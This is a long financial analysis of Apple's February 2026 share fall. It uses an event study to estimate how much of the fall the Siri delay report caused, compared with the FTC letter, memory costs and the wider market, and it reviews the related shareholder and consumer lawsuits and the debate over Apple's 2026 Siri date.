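The Siri report, the FTC letter and Cisco's results were all public before trading began on Thursday, yet Apple opened almost unchanged, which weakens the case that any single piece of news caused the fall. Apple fell later in the day, as did the market. Reuters described indexes that started higher and turned down during the morning. This timing favors the market explanation for Thursday, but not for Friday, when Apple kept falling and the S&P 500 barely moved. Of the news about Apple, the FTC letter fits Thursday's fall better than the Siri report, because investors had already had more than an hour to trade on the Siri report.

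How unusual Apple's fall looks depends on which companies it is compared with. Apple did badly compared with the rest of the Magnificent 7, which makes Molla's demand for an Apple-specific cause reasonable, but a 5% fall is unremarkable compared with Dell and HP, which also build devices around memory chips. Neither group is ideal, because most of the Magnificent 7 don't depend on selling phones or computers, while Dell and HP have much thinner profit margins than Apple and less room to absorb higher costs. Neither comparison can separate the effect of the Siri report from that of the FTC letter, since both were news about Apple alone.

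Memory costs were the clearest threat to Apple's profits. Mark Newman, an analyst at Bernstein, thought they could reduce Apple's margins by 1.5 percentage points by the end of the year, according to Sen (2026), in *Apple Stock To Rise Despite Memory Chip Crunch, Says Top Analyst*. The FTC letter had no obvious cost beyond the review Ferguson requested. A late Siri wouldn't cost Apple much immediately either. Molla herself noted that Apple had just had its best quarter ever without a fully working AI product, which makes it harder to argue that a further delay explains a $200 billion fall. The Siri explanation is plausible only if Apple's share price had included future sales that investors expected from a better assistant.

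Some investors had probably accepted higher memory costs because they thought a better Siri was weeks away. Newman published his estimate the day before the Siri report and told investors not to worry about memory because "the bigger story" would be the new Siri, as Dow Jones' *Here’s How Apple’s Stock Can Surge* reported. He expected it "sometime this year", so a delay from March to September would not have contradicted him. But investors who expected it within weeks had less reason to accept the higher costs after Wednesday afternoon's report, and a few hours later Cisco reminded them of those costs.

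## How much of the fall can be assigned to the Siri report

Financial economists use event studies to estimate how a piece of news affected a company's value. They estimate how far the share would probably have moved without the news and subtract that from the actual move to get the abnormal return. For Apple on February 12, the abnormal return accounts for a little over 3 points of the 5-point fall. That is a practical upper limit on how much of that day's fall the Siri report could have caused, and the timing of the fall suggests that the report's actual effect was much smaller.

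### How an event study works

*Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) describes the standard procedure. A researcher first chooses the event and the event window, the period in which to look for its effect. The window often includes the following day, to capture the effect of news that companies release after trading ends.

The researcher then estimates the normal return, meaning the return to expect if the event had not happened. The usual tool is the market model, which assumes a stable straight-line relation between the share and the market:

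abnormal return = Apple's return − (α + β × market return)

Beta (β) measures how strongly the share moves with the market. With a β of 1.2, a 1% fall in the market normally goes with a 1.2% fall in the share. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move, and is usually close to zero.

Both numbers are estimated from earlier trading, for instance the 120 days before the event window. The researcher plots Apple's return on each of those days against the market's, then uses a standard technique, ordinary least squares, to find the line that best fits the points. The slope of the line is β, and its height where the market return is zero is α. The researcher leaves out the event days because including them would let the fall affect the estimate of Apple's normal returns.

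Apple's daily return won't fall exactly on the line. The differences are called residuals, and their standard deviation measures how much the share typically moves for reasons unrelated to the market. By convention, an abnormal return is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which chance alone would produce about one day in twenty. For a longer window, researchers add up the daily abnormal returns. The standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of days, so it is twice as large for a four-day window as for a single day.

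### Wednesday, Thursday and both together

A β of 1.1 to 1.2 is a plausible assumption for Apple, not an estimate from the 120 days before the Siri report. Alpha is small enough to ignore.

Thursday is the simplest case. The S&P 500 fell 1.57%, so Apple would normally have fallen 1.7% with a β of 1.1, or 1.9% with a β of 1.2. That leaves 3.3 or 3.1 percentage points of its fall unexplained. The market accounts for roughly $70 billion to $76 billion of Apple's $202 billion loss, and the abnormal return accounts for the other $126 billion to $132 billion.

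The choice of β doesn't matter much here. For cases with no earlier data, MacKinlay described a cruder version of the model that sets α to zero and β to one. He recommended it only as a last resort because it can bias the result, but for Apple on Thursday it gives nearly the same answer, 3.4 points. A β of 1.5 would still leave 2.6 points.

Wednesday's reaction has to be measured over less than the full day, because Apple's shares were rising before Bloomberg published the story. Gene Munster compared a 1.2% fall in Apple with a 0.3% fall in the Nasdaq, which leaves an abnormal fall of 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points, or about $35 billion in market value. Apple slipped a little further before the close, ending 1.7% below the day's high. The reaction to the story was probably no larger than 1.7%, since the high may have come before publication and the market was also falling.

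| Window | Apple | Market | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, after the story | −1.2% | −0.3% (Nasdaq) | −0.8 to −0.9 points |
| Thursday | −5.0% | −1.57% (S&P 500) | −3.1 to −3.3 points |
| Both | −6.2% | −1.9% | −4.0 to −4.1 points |

The last row is the sum of the two above it. It is only approximate because it mixes two indexes and leaves out the last part of Wednesday's trading.

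Daily closing prices alone give a misleading result for the two days. By StatMuse's figures, Apple's shares fell 4.4% from Tuesday's close to Thursday's, less than they fell on Thursday alone. Wednesday's gain before the story hides the drop after it.

### Was Thursday's fall unusual?

The 3.1 to 3.3 points are statistically significant under one rough estimate of the normal spread of Apple's residuals but not under the other.

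V-Lab, a project at New York University's Stern School of Business, forecasts how much share prices will vary. Its *Apple Inc Spline-GARCH Volatility Analysis* put Apple's volatility at 34.34% a year for February 17, 2026, or about 2.2% a day. At that level, a one-day move would have to exceed 4.2 points to be statistically significant, and Thursday's abnormal return was smaller than that. But 2.2% is too high for this test because it includes market-wide movements, and because V-Lab used data up to February 13, so the fall itself helped to raise the forecast.

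The other estimate comes from an example in MacKinlay's article. He studied 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993, and classed 238 of them as bad news. The average abnormal return on the day of a bad announcement was −0.68%, with a standard error of 0.098 points. Across 238 cases, that standard error implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for individual announcements. If Apple's residuals in 2026 had a similar standard deviation, the threshold would be about 3 points, and Thursday's residual would just exceed it.

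So the fall was borderline by the usual test. MacKinlay wrote that tests with a single event "are not likely to be useful", and his example shows why. With 238 announcements, he could measure an effect of less than one percentage point very precisely, because the unrelated ups and downs of different companies mostly cancelled out. Apple's fall on February 12 was a single event, so unrelated movements in its share price can't be averaged out in the same way.

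According to E*TRADE's *Two sides to the memory coin* (2026), Apple had 59 daily falls of between 5% and 10% in the 20 years before June 25, 2026, or about three a year. The February fall may not be among them, because it was 4.998%. Falls of this size are rare enough that a specific cause is worth looking for, but Apple has had dozens of them without any bad news about Siri.

A later fall shows that memory costs could move Apple's shares by at least as much as the February fall. The shares fell 6.1% on June 25, when Apple raised its Mac and iPad prices. The news about memory in February was less direct, since it came from Cisco and other companies, but investors plainly cared about the subject.

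### Large moves without a clear cause

A share price can fall sharply without equally significant news. Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, found it difficult to explain more than a third of the variation in stock market returns with economic news, and found that the market's largest moves often came on days without identifiable major news. According to CBS News' *What moves stock prices?*, a researcher who later repeated the study thought the mystery had "deepened" because the unexplained movements had grown.

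Those studies dealt with the whole market, but the economist Richard Roll reported a similar puzzle for individual companies in 1988. If company news moves share prices, the market should explain less of a share's movement on days with news than on days without it. Roll found hardly any difference. In *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2013) found a difference when they used text analysis to identify relevant news. The market explained 33% of the variation in returns on days without news and 16% on days with news they could identify. Roll's result was therefore partly due to how news was measured, and relevant company news does move shares.

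Boudoukh and colleagues also found that extreme moves tended to continue when there was identifiable news and to reverse when there was none. Apple's shares didn't clearly follow either pattern. They fell further on Friday, which fits a reaction to news, but by Tuesday they were slightly above the February 12 close, which looks more like recovery from an overreaction.

Academics designed event studies to examine many companies or many events together, as *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* explains, but lawyers in court cases over share prices use them to judge one event at one company. Oxford Law Blogs (2016) noted two problems that apply to Apple. A standard event study can't reliably separate the effects of news items that come out together. It also has low power at the usual 95% confidence threshold, so it often misses a real effect.

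Suppose the Siri report lowered Apple's value by 1%, about $40 billion, and the standard deviation of the daily residuals was 1.5 percentage points. A one-day test would detect the effect only about one time in ten, because Apple's ordinary daily noise would usually hide it. In nearly all the cases where the test did detect it, the measured fall would have to reach almost 3%, about three times the true effect.

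This is why Dove, Heath and Heaton (2019) concluded in *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation* that such studies systematically overestimate the effect of news on a company's value. The Siri report was selected in a similar way. It became a possible explanation for a $200 billion loss because the shares happened to fall 5% the next day. If they had fallen 1%, few people would have asked what Siri had cost Apple. Some of the 3 points is therefore likely to be bad luck, in addition to any effect of the news.

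### Apple's shares were steady until Thursday morning

The strongest evidence against a large Siri effect on Thursday is the delay between the story and the fall. Event studies assume that prices reflect news immediately if investors are rational. Investors had more than an hour to trade on Gurman's story on Wednesday, and Apple lost about 1% of its value relative to the Nasdaq.

Investors then had the evening to consider the report. Gairola reported late that night that Apple had gained another 0.15% in after-hours trading, to $275.90. On Thursday the stock opened almost unchanged before it fell. If prices absorb news quickly, the opening price already reflected the Siri report, and the report accounts for almost none of Thursday's fall.

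This also weakens the other explanations that rely on Wednesday's news, but to a lesser extent. Investors had part of Wednesday's regular session to respond to the Siri report, but little or none of it to respond to Cisco's results or the FTC letter. After-hours trading is thin, and many large investors wait for the regular session.

Prices sometimes take longer than a day to adjust. In MacKinlay's example, companies with bad earnings news lost an average of 0.68% on the day of the announcement and a further 0.20% the next day. MacKinlay attributed the second loss mostly to announcements made after the market had closed, which would not apply to a story published during trading. If investors were nevertheless slow to react and the same ratio held for Apple, a loss of 0.8 to 0.9 points on Wednesday would imply about 0.3 points on Thursday. Even if the whole 1.7% drop from Wednesday's high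 was a reaction to the Siri report, the implied loss on Thursday would be only half a point.

The Siri report could account for much more of the fall only if something made the story more damaging on Thursday than it was on Wednesday. Follow-up coverage on television or in brokers' notes might have done so, because Bloomberg's wording was cautious and investors may have needed an analyst to tell them whether a slip to iOS 26.5 mattered. But these investors would have had to hold off through the opening and then sell at about the time the whole market turned down.

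It is more plausible that the delay hurt Apple's shares only once market sentiment had changed. In that case, neither the market nor the report would have caused the same fall alone. An event study cannot divide such a loss between them, because it estimates Apple's usual response to the market and counts the rest of the fall as abnormal return.

Munster thought Apple Intelligence had "optionality value", meaning it gave shareholders a chance of a large gain later. A delay of a few months would not remove that chance, so his view doesn't fit a large delayed reaction to the Siri report.

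### The fall after the March 2025 delay

Apple's shares had fallen by almost the same percentage a year before the February 2026 fall, after Apple itself confirmed that the promised Siri features would be late. On Monday, March 10, 2025, the first trading day after that statement, they fell 4.8%, from $239.07 to $227.48.

The rest of the market was falling too. Over the weekend, President Trump had commented on a possible recession. investingLive's *Apple delays Siri AI updates. Stock approaches 200 day MA* reported during Monday's trading that Apple was down 4.2%, Microsoft 3.5% and Alphabet 5.75%. The average loss for Microsoft and Alphabet was slightly larger than Apple's, even though the delayed product was Apple's. Two companies are a poor substitute for a market index, and these prices were from the middle of the day. Even so, attributing all of Apple's 4.8% fall to the Siri report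 would greatly overstate its effect.

The Siri delay did some damage in 2025. On the day of the 2025 fall, Citi cut its forecast for growth in iPhone sales that year from 5% to 2%, because it had expected the new Siri to persuade more people to replace their phones. Two days later, Morgan Stanley lowered its price target for Apple from $275 to $252. In its survey, about half of the iPhone owners who had not upgraded to an iPhone 16 said the late arrival of Apple Intelligence had affected their decision.

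These forecasts give a rough idea of how much a delay should matter. The iPhone brings in a little over half of Apple's sales, so Citi's cut amounted to about 1.5% of one year's total, and Apple would recover some of that when customers upgraded later. Morgan Stanley's cut was larger, at 8%, partly because it thought the new Siri would miss the launch of the iPhone 17 in the fall of 2025. The delay Gurman reported in February 2026 was less serious in that respect, because even if Apple moved some features to iOS 27 in September, they would be ready around the time it normally starts selling new iPhones.

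### National Pension Service v. Apple

A group of shareholders is asking a court to decide how much the 2025 Siri delay cost them. A Florida police pension plan sued Apple in July 2025, and South Korea's National Pension Service later took over as lead plaintiff. Its *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) accuses Apple and several current and former executives of misleading investors about how close the new Siri was to release, and about whether Apple was obeying a court order to let app developers send customers to payment methods outside the App Store. That order came from a lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. The shareholder case is separate from consumers' claims over Apple's advertising.

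Shareholders in such a case have to prove loss causation, which means that a false statement by Apple kept the share price too high and that the price fell because investors learned the truth. If the shares also fell because of a recession scare, Apple doesn't owe shareholders for that part. The court therefore has to separate the causes of the fall, much as anyone trying to explain February 12 does, and its answer could be worth billions of dollars.

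The complaint links these falls to news about Siri or the App Store:

| Period in 2025 | News the complaint blames | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| February 26 | Testimony about the App Store order | 2.7% |
| March 10 | Apple's Siri delay | 4.8% |
| March 12–13 | Morgan Stanley's report on the delay | 5.1% |
| April 3 | Wall Street Journal article on Apple's AI promises | 9.2% |
| May 1–5 | App Store ruling, and Cook's comments on Siri and the case | 6.4% |

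The National Pension Service argues that the timing and size of these falls rule out market conditions as the cause. This is hard to accept for April 3, the first trading day after Trump announced the "Liberation Day" tariffs. The tariffs threatened Apple, which makes most of its products abroad, and a newspaper column about late AI features can't explain much of that day's 9.2% fall. The May losses are hard to assign to one cause because a judge ruled against Apple over the App Store, Apple published its quarterly results, and Cook told investors that Siri needed more time, all within about a day. Even if the shareholders won on both sets of claims, somebody would have to work out which news caused which loss.

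The complaint is also inconsistent about how fast prices move. It relies on the argument that the market for Apple's shares "promptly digested" public information, which lets shareholders claim they were misled through the price even if they never read Apple's statements. Yet it counts two days of losses after the Morgan Stanley report and three after the App Store ruling. Longer windows can be justified when news is complicated, but they also include the effects of more unrelated news.

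The list of dates has also changed. The original complaint, City of Coral Springs Police Officers' Pension Plan's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2025), attributed a 1.2% fall on June 9, 2025 to Apple's silence about the new Siri at WWDC that day. The later complaint leaves out this fall, which is well within Apple's ordinary daily price movement.

Apple asked the judge to dismiss the fraud case on February 25, 2026, less than two weeks after the February fall. It argued that there was no proof its executives knew at the time that the features would be significantly late, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance*. It also said the National Pension Service had taken "a massive and unsupported leap" in blaming fraud for "temporary price drops", according to The Star's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over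 Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026).

The judge has not ruled on that request. Kessler Topaz, the shareholders' law firm, reports in *Apple Inc. (NASDAQ: AAPL) Securities Fraud Class Action* that the court paused the case on July 17, 2026 until the Supreme Court decides a dispute between Apple and Epic over the App Store order. The Supreme Court's docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc.* (2026), lists the argument for January 11, 2027. The shareholder case has a status conference on February 2, probably before the Supreme Court decides. The pause also covers the Siri claims, which are unrelated to the Epic dispute.

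No court has tested the shareholders' account of the 2025 losses. The case won't determine why Apple's shares fell in February 2026, because it covers only people who bought shares between May 3, 2024 and May 1, 2025.

### An estimate for February 2026

The Siri report probably caused between zero and 1 percentage point of Thursday's 5% fall, or at most about $40 billion of the $202 billion drop in Apple's market value. It had already taken 0.8 to 0.9 points off the shares on Wednesday afternoon, which the 5% figure does not include, so its combined effect over the two days was probably about 1 to 2 points.

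The ceiling of about 3.3 points for Thursday is fairly firm, since any reasonable β gives a similar result. The Siri report could account for more only if good news or chance was holding Apple's shares up that day, and no such news stands out. But assigning the full 3.3 points to the report would leave nothing for the FTC letter, memory prices or chance.

Memory prices alone might account for most of the fall. MacKinlay noted that adding an industry index to the market model usually makes little difference, but can help when the companies have a lot in common. Comparing Apple's fall with HP's on Thursday reduces Apple's unexplained loss to half a percentage point, and comparing it with Dell's eliminates the loss. These comparisons probably remove too much, because neither company is a close match for Apple.

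The lower end of the range follows from the timing. The upper end, 1 point, is more of a judgment. It is two to three times the effect implied by MacKinlay's next-day pattern, which allows for investors who read the report late or turned against Apple only when the market fell. Minute-by-minute prices for Apple, HP, Dell and the S&P 500 would allow a better estimate. If Apple fell more sharply than the others just after a broker's note or a television segment about Siri, 1 point would be too low.

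## What Apple told CNBC, and what that left open

Apple responded to the Siri report on Thursday, February 12, the day its shares fell. A CNBC article by Jennifer Elias gave the response in one sentence: "Apple told CNBC it is still on track to launch in 2026." An Apple spokesperson had declined to comment to Bloomberg a day earlier, according to the full text of Gurman's story, which The Star ran as *Apple’s latest attempt to launch the new Siri runs into snags* (2026).

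### Apple's words and CNBC's

Elias put no quotation marks around any part of the sentence, so it is her paraphrase. Apple may have used the phrase "on track", or she may have chosen it. "Launch" could easily be her word, since she had used it in the previous sentence of the extract that MacDailyNews reproduced. She attributed the statement only to "Apple". When Apple admitted the earlier delay in March 2025, Gruber printed its exact words and named the spokeswoman.

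Other sites added quotation marks when they repeated the line. Cassinelli copied Elias's sentence accurately, but his headline put part of it in quotation marks and credited it to CNBC. AppleInsider and Cult of Mac's *Apple pushes back on reports of another Siri delay* presented the same words as a statement from Apple. The heise version was translated from English into German and back, with some words added in square brackets. None of these sites printed anything longer from Apple.

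Steve Kovach paraphrased Apple differently on CNBC television. iDrop News quoted him as telling viewers that "they will do it as promised by the end of this year". He had just said that, according to Bloomberg, a May release might not include everything Apple originally promised. In that context "as promised" suggests the full set of features, which is more than Elias's sentence commits Apple to. iDrop News went further and wrote that Apple had reassured Kovach about "all the promised improvements", adding the word "all" itself.

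Both versions probably come from one exchange with Apple. 9to5Mac and Cult of Mac named Kovach as the person Apple told, while Elias named only CNBC. If there was only one exchange, the two CNBC journalists agreed about the year but left different impressions of how much Apple would release that year.

Accounts of why Apple spoke also differ. AppleInsider wrote that CNBC had asked for comment, while MacRumors wrote that Apple provided the statement because its shares had dropped. Both could be true, since the 5% fall could have prompted both CNBC's request and Apple's reply. CNBC's question may also have differed from Gurman's. Gurman was reporting on Apple's internal plans, whereas Apple could answer CNBC with a date it had already made public. Tim Cook had told Kovach in an earlier interview that the new Siri was still on track for 2026, according to MacTrast's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Assures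 Users More Personalized Siri Still On Track*.

### A renewed commitment or an old date

9to5Mac called the statement a "renewed commitment", and there is a good case for that reading. Cook had last told investors "this year" on January 29. Gurman reported that Apple's March target was still in place in January and that testing had since uncovered fresh problems, so Cook may have spoken before Apple knew how serious they were. By February 12 Apple knew how serious they were, or at least knew what Gurman had published. It could have declined to comment again, but it repeated the date when investors were certain to compare it with his story.

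Apple also had legal reasons to be careful. An investor had sued it in June 2025 for allegedly overstating its timeline for Siri, as Bloomberg Law's *Apple Investor Sues Over iPhone Siri AI Enhancements Delay* (2025) reported, and the pension funds' case over the same delay was still in court. If Apple had privately expected to miss 2026, telling CNBC otherwise would have given the shareholders' lawyers another statement to use against it.

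On this reading, Apple ruled out the outcome people feared most, another delay of about a year like the one it announced in March 2025. iDrop News thought many readers expected such a delay. It found the statement reassuring for anyone worried that the features would have to wait for iOS 27.4 or later, which on Apple's usual schedule would mean the spring of 2027.

AppleInsider took the statement as a mild rebuttal of Gurman's story and argued that executives were unlikely to keep promoting the new Siri if the work was seriously delayed. That argument is weak, because Apple advertised the Siri features with the iPhone 16 in the fall of 2024 while missing its internal targets for them.

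The other reading is that Apple repeated an eight-month-old date and denied nothing. Gurman had included that date in the story Apple was answering, and both of the later releases he named were also due in 2026, so Apple could tell CNBC "2026" without disputing his story. 9to5Mac noted that Apple had neither confirmed nor denied the internal delays, and heise thought Apple was keeping open the option of delaying the features again.

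The lawsuits are also consistent with this reading. They gave Apple a reason to say only what it believed, but also to say as little as possible, and a deadline ten months away is easier to defend than one in March.

Apple could have contradicted Gurman by saying "this spring." The omission is only weak evidence that he was right, because Apple had said in 2025 that it would not name a date until test versions were ready, and it had not yet released the first test version of iOS 26.4.

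MacRumors concluded that there was "no actual delay yet", because Apple had never publicly promised anything earlier in 2026. A commenter quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Gemini-Powered Siri Features Delayed*, objected that companies plan and delay products internally all the time, whatever they have told customers, and that Apple had advertised these features in 2024. MacRumors was right that Apple had not missed its latest public date, but Gurman's story was about Apple's internal schedule. A product can be months behind that schedule and still be within its public deadline.

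The second reading is closer to what Apple said. The timing is the best argument for the first, since a promise repeated after bad news is worth somewhat more than the same promise made before it.

### What would have counted as a launch in 2026

CNBC didn't define "it" or "launch". In Elias's article, "it" most naturally refers to the AI update to Siri she had just discussed, which could mean all three promised features or only the first ones to be ready. "It" probably did not mean the Siri chatbot planned for iOS 27, which Apple had not announced and had no reason to commit to.

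"Launch" could mean a finished product for everyone, the first of several releases, or a public test version, or beta. Apple had introduced Apple Intelligence gradually, starting with a beta.

The table compares several possible outcomes with Apple's statement and with Gurman's story.

| Outcome | Apple's statement | The February report |
|---|---|---|
| All three features in March | Fits | Conflicts, unless Apple changed its plans again |
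| Features released in stages from March or May | Fits | Fits best |
| All three features in September | Fits | Fits, at the latest date Gurman gave |
| A beta in one language by December | Fits if a beta counts as a launch | Fits loosely: Gurman described a possible "preview" but no language limits |
| Some features in 2027 | Fits only if "it" means the first features | Later than Gurman's dates, though he warned that plans could change |
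| Nothing until 2027 | Conflicts | Much later than Gurman's dates |

Apple and Gurman could both be right in most of these cases. Only a full release in March would clearly have fit Apple's statement better than the February report. Even then, Gurman could have pointed to his warning that the situation was "fluid".

Whether Apple had kept its word would have been hardest to judge if several features had slipped into 2027. Under Kovach's version, Apple would have broken its word if any promised feature was missing on December 31. Under Elias's, Apple could have replied that the new Siri had launched and that the remaining features would follow. The answer would have depended on which CNBC journalist had paraphrased Apple more accurately.

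Whether a beta counts as a launch became a practical question in June. Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI at that month's WWDC but committed only to a beta in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Apple Finally Released A Brand-New Siri. Then Its Share Price Cratered* (2026).

### What investors could learn from it

The statement could reassure investors about 2027 but not about March. Suppose an investor read Gurman's story and put the chance of nothing arriving until 2027 at 15%. Suppose also that Apple would certainly have made the statement if it expected to meet its date, and would have made it half the time if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the investor should then lower the 15% to about 8%:

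(0.15 × 0.5) ÷ (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 1) ≈ 0.08

These numbers are invented, but any similar ones would also give a modest improvement. The statement would not help the same investor choose between March, May and September, because Apple could have said the same thing in each case.

Some investors had never feared that the release would slip to 2027. According to Gairola, Gene Munster had read the report on Wednesday as a delay of three to four months, which would mean a release in June or July, so Apple's answer contained nothing new for him. The answer also had nothing to do with memory prices or the FTC letter.

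Cassinelli thought Apple was trying to stop investor sentiment "from getting out of hand". If the Siri report took 1 to 2 percentage points off Apple's share price over two days, as estimated above, even a completely convincing answer could have restored only about that much. Apple's statement was likely to restore less, since it did not say that the features would arrive in March after all.

### Share prices after the statement

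The exact time of Apple's statement is uncertain. Elias wrote that Apple had "just wrapped up" its worst day since April, so that version of her article appeared after trading ended at 4 pm. Kovach may have spoken earlier, because he told viewers that the Bloomberg story had come out "yesterday, around this time", and Bloomberg had published its updated version shortly before 3 pm. If Kovach was fairly precise, investors heard Apple's answer while the market was still open on Thursday.

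Even so, Apple's shares cannot have risen much between the statement and the close. Their lowest price on Thursday was $260.18 and they closed at $261.73, according to StatMuse. Their net gain after the statement was therefore at most $1.55, or 0.6%, no matter when during trading it came out.

Malik (2026) reported in *Apple Stock Posts Worst Day In 10 Months On AI Setback* that the shares did not recover that evening either. On Friday they never rose more than 0.2% above Thursday's close, and they ended the day down 2.3%. The small early gain may have had nothing to do with Siri, because encouraging inflation figures also came out that day.

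The rest of the market did better. The Nasdaq Composite fell 0.2%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/13/2026* (2026), and several companies that had suffered from fears about AI on Thursday recovered part of their losses, but Apple did not.

Some of Apple's fall on Friday had a broader cause. *Stock Market Update* (2026), from the market news service Briefing.com, described heavy selling late in the afternoon and weakness among the largest companies. The S&P 500 technology sector fell 0.5%, which was 1.8 percentage points less than Apple. The gap between Apple and the rest of the sector was somewhat wider, because Apple is one of the sector's largest members and its own fall lowered the average.

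The share prices show no sign that Apple's statement helped, but they don't show that investors disbelieved it. A gap of about 2 points is ordinary for a single day, and the shares might have fallen further if Apple had said nothing. A benefit of perhaps half a point would be too small to detect in these figures.

Apple's shares did rise on Tuesday, February 17, but the statement was five days old by then and there was other news. *Stock Market Today, Feb. 17* (2026) linked the gain to the investment firm Wedbush, which had repeated its recommendation of the shares and its $350 price target. It also mentioned investors' interest in Apple's AI plans, including Siri, and in a product event on March 4. It gave the day's gain as 2.26%, which is the rise from Tuesday's opening price. The gain from Friday's close was 3.2%.

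MacDailyNews thanked Gurman on Friday for "generating irrational dips" that it could profit from. A reader who bought at Thursday's close would have been down 2.3% a day later and up 0.8% by the end of Tuesday.

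## Whether to believe the 2026 date: doubters and defenders

Most of the skeptics who wrote about the new Siri in February 2026 doubted that Apple would release it in March, or that Apple could make it good at all, but they did not predict that it would miss 2026. Apple's defenders had a strong case that it would arrive that year and a weaker case that it would be good.

### The doubters

Siegler, a former technology reporter who writes the blog Spyglass, thought readers had heard the same news half a dozen times in a few years. He conceded that in February a company would normally still have time to keep a promise about 2026. Apple didn't get that benefit of the doubt, partly because Gurman's stories had led "the entire market" to expect the new Siri in iOS 26.4, so Apple looked late even though it had never announced that schedule.

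Siegler blamed Apple for that too. When he used to publish Apple scoops, the company moved fast to plug the leaks, and he found it odd that it had let these run for years. After Apple answered CNBC, he added that its reply matched the framing he had described. His complaint about leaks explains why people were disappointed, but the software would have had the same bugs even if nobody had talked to Gurman and fewer people had known about them.

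Siegler's more serious concern was that he was no longer sure Apple could fix Siri, even with Google's help. The use of personal data had been the new Siri's main selling point in 2024, and Apple was about to go two full years without releasing that feature.

John Gruber's argument was narrower. He thought software in bad shape in February could hardly make iOS 26.4, and that iOS 26.5 would come out too close to WWDC. In the passage Tsai quoted, he described iOS 26.6 as even less likely. With those updates ruled out, the obvious remaining release is iOS 27 in September. Gruber's reasoning counts against a release in March or May but is compatible with Apple's public date.

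Macworld's *Apple just can't get Siri working right* (2026) came closest to doubting the 2026 date. The magazine wrote that it was hard to be confident that important features "won't be delayed further". Its evidence was a list of missed targets, but the list is a little muddled. It says sources named iOS 27 before Apple settled on iOS 26.4, whereas Gurman had reported iOS 26.4 as the target in June 2025. Macworld also called some features "sure to slip further", which is more than Gurman claimed. Its one specific prediction was that Apple might turn the new Siri into an opt-in beta "to save face".

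The developer Manton Reece, also quoted by Tsai, wasn't much concerned with the date. He wrote that OpenAI released major features several times a month, and he didn't see how Apple could compete in AI unless it rethought its way of working and releasing software. On this view, Apple could keep its promise on December 31 and still be behind, because its rivals would have advanced further by then. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since OpenAI can change a chatbot on its own servers while Apple has to update the operating system of a phone that people rely on for calls and payments. But much of the new Siri would also run on servers, so Apple could improve it faster than its usual release schedule allowed.

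### The defenders

The simplest defense was that Apple had missed nothing it had publicly promised. Some people on social media asked how a product could be delayed if Apple had never announced a date for it. The blogger Matt Birchler replied that companies delay internal plans all the time. He mentioned but set aside a stronger objection, that Apple had advertised these features for 2024. The defense works only if the delay is measured from June 2025, when Apple first said 2026. Anyone who bought an iPhone 16 because of the commercials had been waiting since well before then.

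Defenders could also note that September, the latest date in Gurman's story, left more than three months of 2026 to spare. If the features missed the first version of iOS 27, Apple could add them in an update that autumn, as it had done with the first parts of Apple Intelligence in 2024. On an earnings call in April, Cook repeated the promise of a release "this year", and MacRumors (2026) expected the features to come with iOS 27.

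Another argument was that Google's models had removed the main obstacle. Siegler had found this persuasive until Gurman's story appeared. He thought Apple had made a hard but correct decision to stop trying to do all the AI work alone.

But the buggy version of Siri already used Google's technology. A better model should understand requests better, but that alone doesn't let Siri find the right flight in someone's email or make an app carry out a command. Macworld quoted Gurman's report that in-app actions "don't function reliably in all cases". Siegler had been surprised that Apple planned to release anything so soon after the Google announcement, because swapping models could break "a million little edge cases".

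The Google deal may have given Apple more than outsiders knew in February. In late March Tsai added a MacRumors summary of a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Google had given Apple "complete access" to Gemini in Apple's own data centers. Apple could use it for distillation, or training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Smaller models usually answer faster, and some can run on the phone itself. Distillation could therefore help with the slowness testers had described, though it would do less for the unreliable app commands.

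Gene Munster, the investor who had played down the drop on Wednesday, thought a delay of a few months changed little. Gairola summarized the delay as three to four months, but Munster's post, reproduced in the article, said "3-7 months", which could mean as late as October, counting from March. Munster believed Apple would "eventually get it right" and benefit greatly from personalized AI. He was defending Apple as an investment, and "eventually" could mean 2027 as well as 2026.

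### How much the missed dates should count

The doubters were right that Apple had a bad record, but its record was worse for spring releases than for whole years. The internal targets that Gurman reported had slipped by roughly six months, then one or two, then ten. To miss 2026 altogether, Apple would have had to slip about nine months past its March target. Only one of the three earlier slips was that long, and it came when Apple replaced one design of the new Siri with another.

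Three cases are too few to give a probability, but they suggest that another delay was likely and that a delay into 2027 would probably have required something as drastic as a second redesign. Apple was already working on another redesign, the chatbot version planned for iOS 27. If it held back the late features for that version and the redesign was also delayed, 2027 was a real possibility. This was the best argument for doubting the 2026 date. The complete set of promised Siri features was also more likely to miss 2026 than a first release was, since a single late feature would leave the set incomplete.

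### The Landsheft settlement

Apple's record also includes selling iPhones before the features existed. Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple over this in a federal court in California (Landsheft v. Apple). Claims Journal (2026) dated the lawsuit to 2024 and described it as alleging harm to shareholders. But the parties' *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) gives the filing date as March 19, 2025, twelve days after Apple admitted the delay, and lists only claims concerning people who bought phones. Berg (2026), in *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*, noted that the settlement does not resolve the separate shareholder suits over the same delay.

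Landsheft accused Apple of false advertising and unfair competition under California law, as well as fraud and breach of contract. The court combined the case with seven similar ones, and the joint complaint added claims under the consumer protection laws of 37 other states. The buyers argued that they had paid extra for Siri features that weren't there. Apple replied that it had said from the start features would arrive over time, and that it had already delivered nearly two dozen others.

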